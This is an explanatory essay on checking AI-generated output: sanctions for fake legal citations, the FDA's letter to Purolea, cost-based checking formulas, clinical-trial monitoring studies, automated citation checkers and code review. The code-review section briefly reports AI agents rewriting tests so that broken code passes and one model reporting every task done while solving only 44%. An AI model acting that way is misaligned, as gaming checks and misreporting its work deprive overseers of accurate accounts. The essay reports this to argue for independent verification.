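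When several lawyers sign a filing, courts have held each of them to the duty to check its sources, even those who trusted colleagues to do it, but have punished them according to their part in the failure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority had broken the rule on signatures. It released one from further sanctions and based the others' sanctions on their roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a similar decision by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware. Three lawyers had broken professional rules, but the judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

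### What ABA Formal Opinion 512 permits

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organisation of US lawyers, takes a more flexible position. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, though states base their binding rules on the same model rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

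In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already compared summaries of a smaller set with the documents by hand and found them accurate. The lawyer may also need to check less when the tool is built for legal work or the task is something like generating ideas, particularly if past experience with the tool is good reason to trust it.

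For court filings, the opinion is close to the strict view. It requires lawyers to review AI output, including its analysis and citations, before they submit it, and to correct any misstatements of law or fact. They must also add any controlling authority the output omits, and opening the cited sources would not reveal such omissions. The flexibility applies mainly to work that is not submitted to a court.

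A test on a sample can justify more when the sample is larger. Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 contracts, checks the summaries of 100 chosen at random and finds no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, that rules out an error rate above about 3%, so up to 27 of the other 900 summaries could still be wrong. This may be good enough for a rough overview of a company's obligations, but it would do little to reassure a client whose most important contract was one of the 27.

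Past experience is weaker evidence than a test because it may come from an older version of the tool. An article in National Law Review calls the opinion inconsistent because the opinion describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target" yet lets lawyers review less based on their experience with them. The criticism is fair if a lawyer relies on how well the tool did last year, but less so if the lawyer retests it after each update. Under the California guidance, lawyers should reassess their tools periodically because the tools change.

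### The FDA's letter to Purolea

The rule that a person must check AI output before anyone relies on it also applies in drug manufacturing, even to documents that may only be used inside the firm. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told them it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. According to *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, the agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making a product.

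Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. The firm had also distributed its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it.

Drug manufacturers must have a quality unit, a group with the authority to approve or reject procedures and products. Purolea's quality unit had failed to ensure that the firm established or followed procedures, that anyone reviewed each batch's production records before its release, and that the manufacturing process had adequate controls. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

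Like the courts' rule, the FDA's requirement means that a responsible person has to examine everything and cannot blame the tool. But that person must look for different things, because the FDA wanted the documents to be accurate and to comply with manufacturing regulations. A reviewer who didn't already know the regulations could open every source the documents cited without noticing that process validation was missing.

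Purolea is an extreme example, and AI was only part of the problem. The investigators found insects and filth in the plant, and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. A quality unit that did not make sure anyone read batch records might not have read AI-written procedures carefully either, whatever the rule. The letter is good evidence of what the regulator expects, but not that the requirement would have worked at this firm.

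### Does full checking cancel the time saved?

The main practical objection to the strict view is that checking every source uses up the time AI was meant to save. Lijo calculates that when a model writes the draft, review already accounts for almost all the time the work still takes. Lawyers are also under pressure to show savings. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, cites a survey of 657 in-house lawyers in which 59% reported no AI savings from their outside firms and 61% planned to press for changes in pricing and delivery. Refusing to use AI may not be safe either. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal body, concluded that a professional can be negligent for declining to use AI where a reasonable colleague would have used it.

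Supporters can reply that the duty covers only what a lawyer files or an organisation releases. A lawyer may ask an AI system for 50 cases, discard 43, and read only the seven that stay in the brief. Checking ordinary court papers would then take a modest amount of time. The Alabama firm had outside counsel re-examine 330 filings, which contained about 2,400 citations, or roughly seven each. Assuming ten minutes per citation, the signer would need a little over an hour per filing. The *Lacey* brief, with 27 citations, would have taken four and a half hours. Some opinions take much longer than ten minutes to read, but a lawyer drafting by hand would have had to read them too.

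The reply works less well for people who release most of what they write. A consultant whose report cites 200 documents cannot discard most of them before checking, and would spend more than 33 hours opening them all at the same ten minutes each.

The view also fails when work causes harm without being filed. Purolea's procedures were internal documents that its factory could use to make drugs without showing them to a court or customer. Similarly, a client can lose a good claim by dropping it because of an AI-written legal memo that nobody files. The State Bar of California accordingly makes lawyers responsible for all outputs, decisions and advice as well as filings. But for work outside court, it asks for the review that reasonable learning and skill require, which is less strict than requiring lawyers to open every source.

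The rule is even harder to apply to sorting documents. The British taskforce says a solicitor might be negligent for failing to advise a client to consider AI-assisted review of a large set of documents. Such a review saves time because nobody reads most of the documents. If the tool wrongly sets aside an important email, that email will not appear in the filing, so a signer who checks every source in the filing will not see it.

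To cover the factory's procedures, the client's memo and the discarded email, the duty would have to apply whenever somebody relies on AI output, whether or not it leaves the organisation. But people in most organisations rely on a great deal of AI output, and if a signer had to open every source behind it, much of the time saved would disappear.

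## The view that checking should follow the cost of an error

A wrong figure in a court filing can lose a case, while the same mistake in a note to a colleague may take only a short email to correct. People who favour proportionate checking would therefore verify every source in some drafts, check a sample of others and let people use the rest unchecked. Their main argument is that reviewers have limited time. If reviewers spend an hour verifying routine meeting notes, they cannot spend it on the court filing, so a rule that demands the same care everywhere can leave the most harmful errors in place.

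Under this view, the organisation decides in advance how closely to check each kind of draft, rather than leaving the choice to a busy reviewer. It compares the cost of a check with the cost of the errors the check would prevent.

### How long a check should take

Lijo turns this comparison into a formula. Suppose an AI draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, a reviewer needs k minutes on average to find the error and R minutes to repair it. An undetected error takes c minutes of somebody's time later, and c is larger than R.

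Lijo borrows a rule about searching from a 1946 US Navy report by Koopman. A reviewer who has not yet found an error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. The chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/k), where e is about 2.718. If k is five minutes, the reviewer misses 37% of errors after five minutes, 14% after ten and 5% after fifteen, so the reviewer finds many more errors in the early minutes than in the later ones.

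The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is then:

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/k)

V is the time spent checking. The average repair time would be qR if the reviewer found every error, and the rest of the formula is the extra time added by the errors the reviewer misses.

The first minute of checking reduces that extra cost by roughly q(c − R)/k minutes. It is worth spending only if it saves more than a minute, so q has to be greater than k/(c − R). This is the checking threshold, the error rate below which checking a draft costs more than the errors it would catch. Each further minute saves less than the one before, and the reviewer should stop when another minute would save only a minute. That happens when q(c − R)e^(−V/k)/k equals 1. Solving for V gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

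k × ln(q ÷ threshold)

Suppose three documents each have a 10% chance of containing an error. An error in any of them takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair. The documents differ only in the cost of missing an error.

| | Internal note | Board memo | Court filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an escaped error (c) | 30 minutes | 600 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Checking threshold | 25% | 0.85% | 0.083% |
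| Best checking time | None | About 12 minutes | About 24 minutes |
| Share of errors the check finds | None | 92% | 99% |
| Chance that an error escapes | 10% | 0.85% | 0.083% |

Errors in an unchecked note lose three minutes on average, and the first minute of checking would save less than half a minute. Errors in an unchecked memo lose an hour on average. A 12-minute check reduces the total to about 18 minutes, including repairs and the errors it misses. An error in the court filing loses ten times as much time as one in the memo, but the filing warrants only about twice as much checking, because so few errors are found in the later minutes.

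Twenty-four minutes is far less than the four and a half hours it might take to open all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief. Much of the difference comes from setting k, the average time to find an error, at five minutes. That may be realistic for a one-page document with its sources at hand, but not for a long brief. If k were an hour, the best checking time for the filing would be about two hours and 18 minutes.

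For the memo, the same change would raise the threshold to just over 10%, and the best checking time would drop to zero. A reviewer who used the formula as it stands would then skip the memo because its errors were hard to find. A better response is to make the errors easier to find, for example by linking every figure in the draft to the exact line of its source. If that halved k from five minutes to two and a half, the best check of the memo would take eight minutes instead of 12, and half as many errors would escape.

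### Better drafts and clean audits

Suppose a new AI system cuts the memo's error rate from 10% to 1%. The best checking time falls from 12 minutes to less than one, but the chance that an error escapes stays at 0.85%, because a reviewer who follows the formula stops when the chance of a remaining error falls to that threshold. Fewer errors escape only once the system's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point there is no longer any reason to check.

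A manager who buys a better system in the hope of fewer mistakes may therefore get only faster work. Keeping the check at 12 minutes would instead cut the chance of an escaped error about tenfold. By Lijo's accounting that wastes time, but an organisation may reasonably prefer it if it suspects it has underestimated the cost of an error. Lijo predicts that better drafts leave escaped errors unchanged, but has not tested this on people.

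Leaving the memo unchecked would require evidence that its error rate is below 0.85%, and that evidence has to come from audits, meaning checks thorough enough to find any error in a draft. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of finding no error in n audits would be 0.9915ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 352 audits. An organisation that wants 95% confidence therefore needs about 352 clean audits in a row. It needs only 11 for the internal note, which has a 25% threshold, and about 3,600 for the court filing.

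Even at 12 minutes each, 352 audits would take 70 hours, and real audits would have to be more thorough. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, well under the memo's threshold, deserves to pass, but it would have only a 17% chance of getting through all 352 audits without an error. The organisation would also have to repeat the audits after a major update. For important documents, it will often be simpler to keep checking than to prove that checking is unnecessary.

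### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's c includes every minute an escaped error costs, whoever spends it, but the person deciding how long to check may count only their own minutes. Suppose a wrong figure in the board memo costs the company 600 minutes but costs its author only 30, for an apology and a corrected version. Counting only those 30 minutes, the author gets a threshold of 25% and concludes that the memo needs no check. Skipping the check saves the author 12 minutes but leaves the company with an average cost of an hour instead of about 18 minutes.

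The most serious weakness of proportionate checking is that the people who judge how much harm an error would do are often not the people who would suffer it. This problem also arises between a law firm and the clients and courts that rely on its filings. The person who sets the level of checking should at least be accountable for the whole loss, which usually rules out the author of the draft.

Some losses, such as an injury to a patient, are also hard to express in minutes. The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 600,000 minutes as equal to a certain loss of 600 minutes. An organisation that could not survive the larger loss should check more than the formula indicates.

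The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Suppose the memo's reviewer believes it is 1% when it is really 10%. The reviewer then checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of memos go out with an error. Lijo calculates that this saves about 12 minutes of working time per memo but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A reviewer who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume that the drafts are worse than they look.

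Other assumptions also fail. Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, but the *Lacey* brief had about nine bad citations. Lijo also assumes that a repaired draft is sound, which the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* was not. The search rule implies that every error will eventually be found, but an omission may never be.

Correctly calculating whether each draft is worth checking can still lead to very little checking overall. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of its author's reputation, defined as the probability that the paper is correct. Suppose a correct paper is worth 1 to a reader and an incorrect one does 2 units of damage. If checking costs 0.2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9, ignore those below that range, and trust those above it.

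In Kuhle's model, more papers compete for the same readers as the cost of writing falls. Readers' time becomes more valuable, so checking costs them more. Once that cost reaches 0.5, they check only authors whose reputation is between 0.5 and 0.75, and at two-thirds they check nobody. They then ignore unknown authors and read established ones without checking their work. Kuhle finds that this process can reverse if AI cuts the cost of checking faster than the cost of writing.

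This is a theoretical result about research papers, but something similar could happen in an office. As drafts pile up, reviewers would check a draft only if they expected a larger saving from doing so, and drafts from trusted colleagues would be the first to go out unchecked. To prevent this, an organisation needs some categories of work that nobody may release unchecked, however long the queue is.

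### A rule for sorting outputs

Few offices will estimate q, k, R and c for every document. They can get most of the benefit by asking who relies on the output, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the recipient would notice a mistake, and whether a source exists.

An output needs more checking when people outside the team rely on it, because errors usually harm them in ways its author doesn't see. It also needs more when the harm is permanent. A company can correct a wrong price on its website within minutes, though it may have to honour orders it has already accepted. Nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. Checking matters somewhat less when the recipient would notice a mistake. Colleagues who attended a meeting will probably notice if the notes assign a task to the wrong person, but a board member reading a revenue figure has no reason to doubt it.

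A reviewer can check a statement against its source, if it has one. A statement without a source, like a forecast or a recommendation, needs just as much checking, but by another method, such as repeating the calculation or asking a specialist. If a factual claim should have a source but nobody can find one, the safest course is to remove the claim.

| Output | What happens if it is wrong | Check |
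|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a workshop | The person who asked discards a bad idea | None |
| Notes for people who attended the meeting | They notice and send a correction | None |
| Summaries of 1,000 routine contracts, for a rough overview | Colleagues may not notice, but can correct the overview later | Random sample |
| Board memo proposing a purchase | Directors may commit money because of a figure they cannot check | Every source behind the decision, and a sample of the background |
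| Court filing | A client may lose a claim, and a judge may rely on false law | Every source |
| Procedure for making a drug | Patients are harmed and cannot tell why | Every source, and a specialist's search for missing requirements |

The board memo shows why it can be better to sort statements than whole documents. A memo might contain two figures that the purchase depends on and 30 sentences of market history. A reviewer who spreads 12 minutes evenly over it may give the two figures less than a minute.

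The rule has to be applied again when an output's use changes. An analyst may reasonably leave an internal note unchecked, but if someone later copies a figure from it into the board memo, an error in that figure would take up 600 minutes instead of 30. The person copying it may assume the analyst checked it, which is the mistake the lawyers made in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

### What a sample can show

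Sampling suits large sets of similar items, such as the contract summaries that Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers test by hand. It can estimate how common errors are, but it is a poor way to remove them. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong and a reviewer checks 20 at random, each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that the reviewer finds none of the errors is therefore 0.95^20, or about 36%.

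If a reviewer checks a random sample of 20 items and finds no errors, that rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 5% of items are wrong, the reviewer would need to check 59.

Correcting the errors found in a sample does not solve the problem either. On average, a sample of 20 contains one of the 50 errors, which leaves 49 in the 980 summaries that nobody has opened. The organisation therefore has to decide beforehand what it will do if a sample is bad, such as check every summary or go back to writing them by hand. If it corrects only the sample, it releases the rest despite evidence that they are unreliable.

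Random samples work best for catching errors that are spread widely or follow a pattern, such as when a system always misreads the same kind of clause. They work badly for rare errors that are very costly. If one contract in a batch of a thousand is worth more than all the others together, a reviewer should check that one and sample the rest.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have tested proportionate checking on a large scale. In a clinical trial, staff at each hospital copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's own forms. Traditionally, monitors then visited the hospitals and compared the forms with the records, often entry by entry. Researchers call this work source data verification. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's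 cost.

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) made the most direct comparison of full and risk-adapted checking in the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to one or the other. Under full checking, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted checking, they still confirmed that every patient existed and had consented. In medium-risk trials, they verified the remaining key data for at least 20% of patients at sites without noticeable problems and at least 50% at sites with them. They also checked everything for one patient per site, to look for systematic errors.

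Independent auditors who did not know how each site had been checked later examined the records of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major problem for 64.2% of patients at the fully checked sites and 59.2% at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference, and calculated that full checking could lower the share of patients with a major problem by at most about eight percentage points. Full checking took 2.7 times as much time on site as the other kind.

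The partial checks also gave a fair picture of how common problems were, which is good evidence that sampling can measure quality. When monitors examined a patient's records in all the main areas, they found problems for 62.0% of patients under full checking and 64.1% under risk-adapted checking.

The comparison is weaker evidence that light checking keeps errors out, because most patients in both groups had a major problem that nobody had fixed. Many of these problems were failures to follow complicated trial rules, such as a missed blood test before the next round of treatment. A monitor can see from the records that a test was missed but cannot go back and perform it, which may partly explain why full verification did no better than light checking.

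Full checking may have helped with one kind of serious error. Sites had reported some serious adverse events (grave medical problems during the trial) late or not at all. Of these, 18% remained unreported at fully checked sites, compared with 31% at the others. Brosteanu and colleagues also left out high-risk trials, where the risk-adapted approach requires nearly as much checking as the full one. Their results therefore support less checking only when the risk is low or moderate.

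A more recent trial, I-SPY COVID, did no source data verification while it was enrolling patients. It tested drugs on 1,111 people with severe COVID-19 at a time when monitors could not visit hospitals. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and a committee of intensive-care doctors reviewed every death and serious adverse event. One of the trial's funders later required a retrospective check. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on that check, in which monitors reviewed 340,532 entries from 333 patients.

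The check led to changes in 1,234 entries, or 0.36%. Nine patients' recovery dates changed, and monitors found two unrecorded adverse events. None of the trial's conclusions changed. The work cost $6.1 million and took 61,073 hours, or about 49 hours for each changed entry. By Lijo's reasoning, it would have been worthwhile only if leaving an average error in place would have wasted more than 49 hours.

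The true yield may have been lower still, because Abbasi and colleagues could not always tell corrections that came from the check from those staff were making anyway. The error rate may not represent the whole trial, because the sites and monitors chose which patients' records to check. The result also depended on the daily checklist and the doctors' committee. The researchers had kept a full review of the worst events and moved much of the checking to when staff recorded the data, rather than simply checking less.

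Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 systematic review, found eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. In the two that compared risk-based with extensive on-site checking, the risk of a major problem was about the same under both (a ratio of 1.03). The plausible range was 0.81 to 1.33, so the review could not rule out a risk a third higher under risk-based checking. In another study, major problems were found for 6.4% of participants with annual visits and 3.8% without. Some problems evidently went unnoticed without visits, though none seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

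A lighter check can look better than it is if researchers count only the errors it finds. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* cites a Japanese trial in which sites with partial verification needed 30% less on-site monitoring time and had fewer data corrections. The article presents having fewer corrections as an advantage of partial verification, but there would also be fewer corrections if monitors missed more errors.

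Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found the same gap throughout the field. None of the articles measured what proportion of existing errors source data verification catches. The studies compared one method with another, so it isn't known how many errors even full verification misses. They conclude that reducing verification without knowing which serious errors will go undetected is contrary to good practice. Their argument also weakens the case for full verification, since nobody knows how much protection it gives.

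Regulators have nonetheless adopted the proportionate approach. Under the current international standard, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the organisation running a trial must consider how likely a harm is, how easily someone would detect it, and how much it would affect patients or the results. It should then keep its controls proportionate to the risk. The guideline's principles and main annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. In the US, the FDA issued its own version, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)* (2025), as final guidance in September 2025.

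*Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* shows how researchers applied such a rule. They classed consent, adverse events and the trial's main outcome as high risk, its secondary outcomes as medium risk, and everything else as low risk.

These results may not carry over to AI drafts. Staff entered most of the trial data with the medical records in front of them, so I-SPY COVID's error rate of 0.36% is what remained after this built-in check. If an AI system filled in the forms from a summary, it might invent values, and nobody would check the record before the monitor did. Automation as such was not a problem in the trial, since the error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29% at sites that began copying some data directly from electronic records. But that software transferred existing values, whereas a language model generates text that may not match any record.

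### Waiting until a decision depends on the answer

The harm an error would do is often unknown when an AI system produces an idea, because nobody has decided whether to use it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, November 2026) proposes a way for researchers to postpone checking without forgetting it. An unverified idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. If researchers design an experiment around it or base another claim on it, they take on verification debt, which is the checking they still have to do before they can rely on the work.

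Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research teams set decision gates, points at which a project cannot continue until someone has checked the claims that the next step depends on, or a named person accountable for the work has explicitly accepted the remaining debt. To show what needs checking, the team keeps a map that connects questions, claims, assumptions, sources and tests. The map records whether each item came from a person or an AI system, who has checked it and when. A paper attached to a claim counts as support only after someone has read it and confirmed that it contains the evidence.

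In the simplest example, a researcher makes a claim that rests on an assumption suggested by an AI system, and the team checks both. The AI system then proposes a second claim based on the first, and the researcher schedules a test of it. The team cannot adopt the second claim until someone completes the test. If the test fails, or the team later revises the original assumption, everything that depends on the affected claim or assumption goes back for review.

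The same method would suit a company looking for a business to buy. An analyst could ask an AI system to describe 30 candidates and leave the descriptions unchecked while colleagues discuss them. Before the company approached three of the candidates, someone would verify the figures behind that choice. Checking three descriptions in full takes a tenth of the work of checking 30, and the checking happens just as the cost of an error rises.

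But the unchecked descriptions have already influenced which 27 companies dropped out. If the AI system wrongly reported that the best candidate was heavily in debt, that company would never reach the gate and nobody would discover the mistake. Rejecting a candidate is also a decision, so a careful team would verify the main reason for at least the closest rejections.

A manager with a deadline could also abuse the option to accept debt by accepting all of it. The gate would then record the unchecked claims without stopping any of them. That is still better than not knowing which claims are unchecked, since someone can return to them later. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a tidy map may make a weak argument look more authoritative and that a recorded check may have been superficial. They present the method as a proposal for others to test, and suggest measuring whether it helps teams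 find serious errors and how much time teams spend maintaining the map.

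## The view that software should check first

Proportionate checking rations reviewers' time, while software could reduce the time each draft needs. On this view, a program checks every citation, quotation and figure in every draft, settles the ones it can and passes the rest to a person. Reviewers then spend their time judging things like whether an argument works, instead of looking for a sentence in an old court opinion.

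### Checking every item

A program does not tire, so it checks the last citation in a long document the same way as the first. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in research, used a program to check 2.2 million citations, and the program flagged 2,530 whose details it could not match. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 18 years to look up all 2.2 million at one minute each, but about 420 hours to follow up the flagged ones at ten minutes each.

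Without software, people are unlikely to check every item thoroughly. In the study's survey, 76.7% of reviewers did not thoroughly inspect references. Reviewers also have more fabricated references to catch. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

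You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, turn the argument into a ratio they call verification pressure:

number of claims × cost of checking one ÷ checking capacity

If the ratio is above 1, reviewers can check only a fraction of the claims. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 claims a month, each takes two hours to check, and its reviewers have 500 hours. The ratio is 4, so they can check a quarter of the claims. Software that cut each check to half an hour would let them check every claim. An AI system that only predicted the reviewers' scores would produce more scores without checking any more claims.

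In the model by You et al., authors also respond to how much reviewers check. When reviewers check less often, an author gains more by making work look right instead of getting it right. You et al. divide the cost of each check by how decisive its evidence is, so a quick check that settles little, such as confirming only that a cited case exists, counts as expensive.

### An automated citation check

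The made-up quotation from *National Steel Products* in the *Lacey* brief shows what each step can and cannot do.

| Step | What decides the result | Result for *National Steel Products* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract each claim and its citation | Fixed rules for the citation, usually a model's judgement for the claim | The program records the case, page 489, the quotation and the point it supports |
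| 2. Confirm that the source exists | Mechanical | The case is real |
| 3. Find the quoted words | Mechanical | The words are not in the opinion |
| 4. Compare the figures | Mechanical, though a model may have to pair them up | In the corrected brief, the genuine sentence is on page 483, not 489 |
| 5. Test whether the passage supports the claim | A model's judgement | The model has no passage to test until the lawyers supply a real one |
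| 6. Pass doubtful cases to a person | A person's judgement | The reviewer sees the quotation beside the real page |

Citations follow set formats, so fixed rules can extract most of them, but *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that existing tools often make errors when a reference departs from the standard form. The program should list whatever it failed to extract, because otherwise a citation it overlooked will seem to have passed.

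To confirm that a source exists, the program searches a database and scores how closely the best match fits. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labelled a reference "existing" if it scored at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it fell in between. The researchers compared these labels with human judgements on a sample of 100 citations. "Existing" was right 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88%. "Unresolved" was right only 43% of the time, but that label was meant for cases that needed another look.

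A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a similar test of another checker. All 75 citations the checker had confirmed were real, but so were eight of the 75 it had classed as hallucinated. An AI model with web search provided the second opinion, so the figures are less certain than those from a human check would be. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends manually reviewing citations that fail the check instead of rejecting them automatically, because indexes have gaps.

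Law has the same problem. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, is still incomplete. Canada's free database covers every jurisdiction but does not let AI agents search it. Judges also discuss invented cases in real opinions when they sanction lawyers, so a program that searched only for a case's name could mistake one of these mentions for proof that the case existed. Westlaw, a commercial legal database, adds a notice near the top of such opinions within a day or two, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

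Matching quotations is simpler. The program ignores differences in spacing and punctuation, allows for marked omissions, and looks for the remaining words in the source. This would probably have helped Jason Greaves, a lawyer who used Claude to draft a motion in a dispute over layoffs at the US disaster agency. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that Greaves sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking and checked himself whether the cited cases applied, but did not double-check the quotations. A program that compares the words would catch a false quotation that a person checking for relevance can easily miss.

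However, the program has nothing to match if a lawyer deletes the quotation marks and keeps the false claim, as happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Only the fifth step can catch that error. For this step, a model should read the passage the program retrieved rather than rely on its memory of the case, which may be wrong. It should also copy out the words it relied on, so that the program can confirm they are in the source. The model may still misinterpret the passage, but a reviewer can see in a minute what the interpretation was based on.

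If people see only the citations that the model flags as doubtful, they will miss the errors in those it approves. They therefore also need to check a random sample of the approved citations.

### State Farm's lawyers and the check that did not happen

Lawyers can also rely on an automated check that never took place. A fire damaged Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga's home in 2020, and she sued her insurer, State Farm, and others after the rebuilding went wrong. In August 2026 her lawyers told the Los Angeles Superior Court that State Farm's motions cited cases that did not exist.

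CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes the explanations that State Farm's outside lawyers filed. Jacquelene Robinson, who had used an AI tool called Irys, wrote that she had wrongly thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription, which she believed "performed an internal cite check". She confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that were not in the cases. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, said he had not known anyone had used AI, but accepted full responsibility.

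The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026). The judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a sanction one cent higher would have required a notice to the State Bar.

In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa found that Irys's current documentation describes a separate Cite Check function and a case search that uses CourtListener, but cautions that this does not establish which version or features Robinson had. The separate function shows how easy the mistake is to make, since a tool can include a citation check without running it on every draft.

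The case is evidence against trusting a product's claim that it has checked citations. It is not evidence against automated checking itself, because a working check of whether the cited cases existed should have flagged all seven. A useful check leaves a report that lists each citation, the database searched, the result and the version of the draft. Without such a report, the signer should assume that the check did not happen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly recommends that, for software, the record of a check identify the versions of both the work and the checking program.

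### Automated checks on code

Programmers can automate more of the checking than lawyers can, because a computer can run draft code. Tests and typed interfaces both catch errors without relying on a model's assessment. A test runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A typed interface specifies what kind of data each part of a program accepts and returns, so a tool can reject a mismatch, such as a date where a price should be, before the program runs.

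After software has checked the code, a person can review the rest more easily if the changes are small. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells to software teams, in which AI agents' changes were 51% larger on average. Osmani advises programmers to tell their agents to work in smaller pieces, because reviewers tend to reject a huge change or approve it without reading it.

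Tests can also mislead, because an agent may break something and then rewrite the test so that the broken behaviour passes. Osmani therefore recommends reading changes to the tests more carefully than changes to the code. Another safeguard is mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately puts a fault into the code and checks whether any test fails. It works like a seeded error, except that it measures the tests instead of a reviewer. An agent's report that it has finished is no substitute for an outside check. In Jarmak's results from 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work every time but had solved only 44% of the tasks according to such a check.

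Some experienced developers have stopped reading every line. Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, produces about 40 changes a day with 20 to 30 agents. According to Osmani, Chen writes detailed plans, lets the agents work from them for hours, and uses an automated gate to check the code before it joins the main program. Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck. A person still thinks about what the code should do, but does so before the agents write it.

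Osmani agrees that there is now too much code for people to realistically read every line. In the Faros data, which covered 22,000 developers, changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI more heavily, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing them. If much of the code will go unread anyway, it is better to choose which parts go unread and run automated checks on them before they are merged. But Chen has no large team or ten-year-old system to maintain, and the number of changes does not show how many faults they contain. Osmani would keep a person on the parts where a failure would do serious damage, and does not merge code just because an AI reviewer has approved it.

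Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's AI code reviewer as incorrect. That means the reviewer raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many faults it missed. In a separate benchmark, one product caught about 82% of bugs and another caught 44%.

Jarmak advises making correctness "cheap to challenge" and giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. A stronger form of the principle is that verifying a draft must take less effort than accepting it. This can't be true of the reviewer's time alone, because accepting a draft may take one click. An organisation can come closer by displaying the source beside the claim, which makes verification quick, and by refusing any draft that arrives without evidence, which makes acceptance harder. Osmani would require a statement of purpose, the test results and proof that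 someone ran the code. The person submitting the change then does some of the work that would otherwise fall to the reviewer.

### Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can have access to every source and still not open them. In the experiment behind the earlier finding about misleading error rates, Lijo had a cheap model, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, write briefs containing nine figures from three companies' filings, then altered one figure in some of them, for example by swapping digits or using the wrong period. A stronger model, Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs with a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief.

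When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the share of errors caught rose with it.

| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The model caught none of the errors by reading the brief alone. With one lookup, it found the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have, so it had some ability to pick out suspicious figures. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts.

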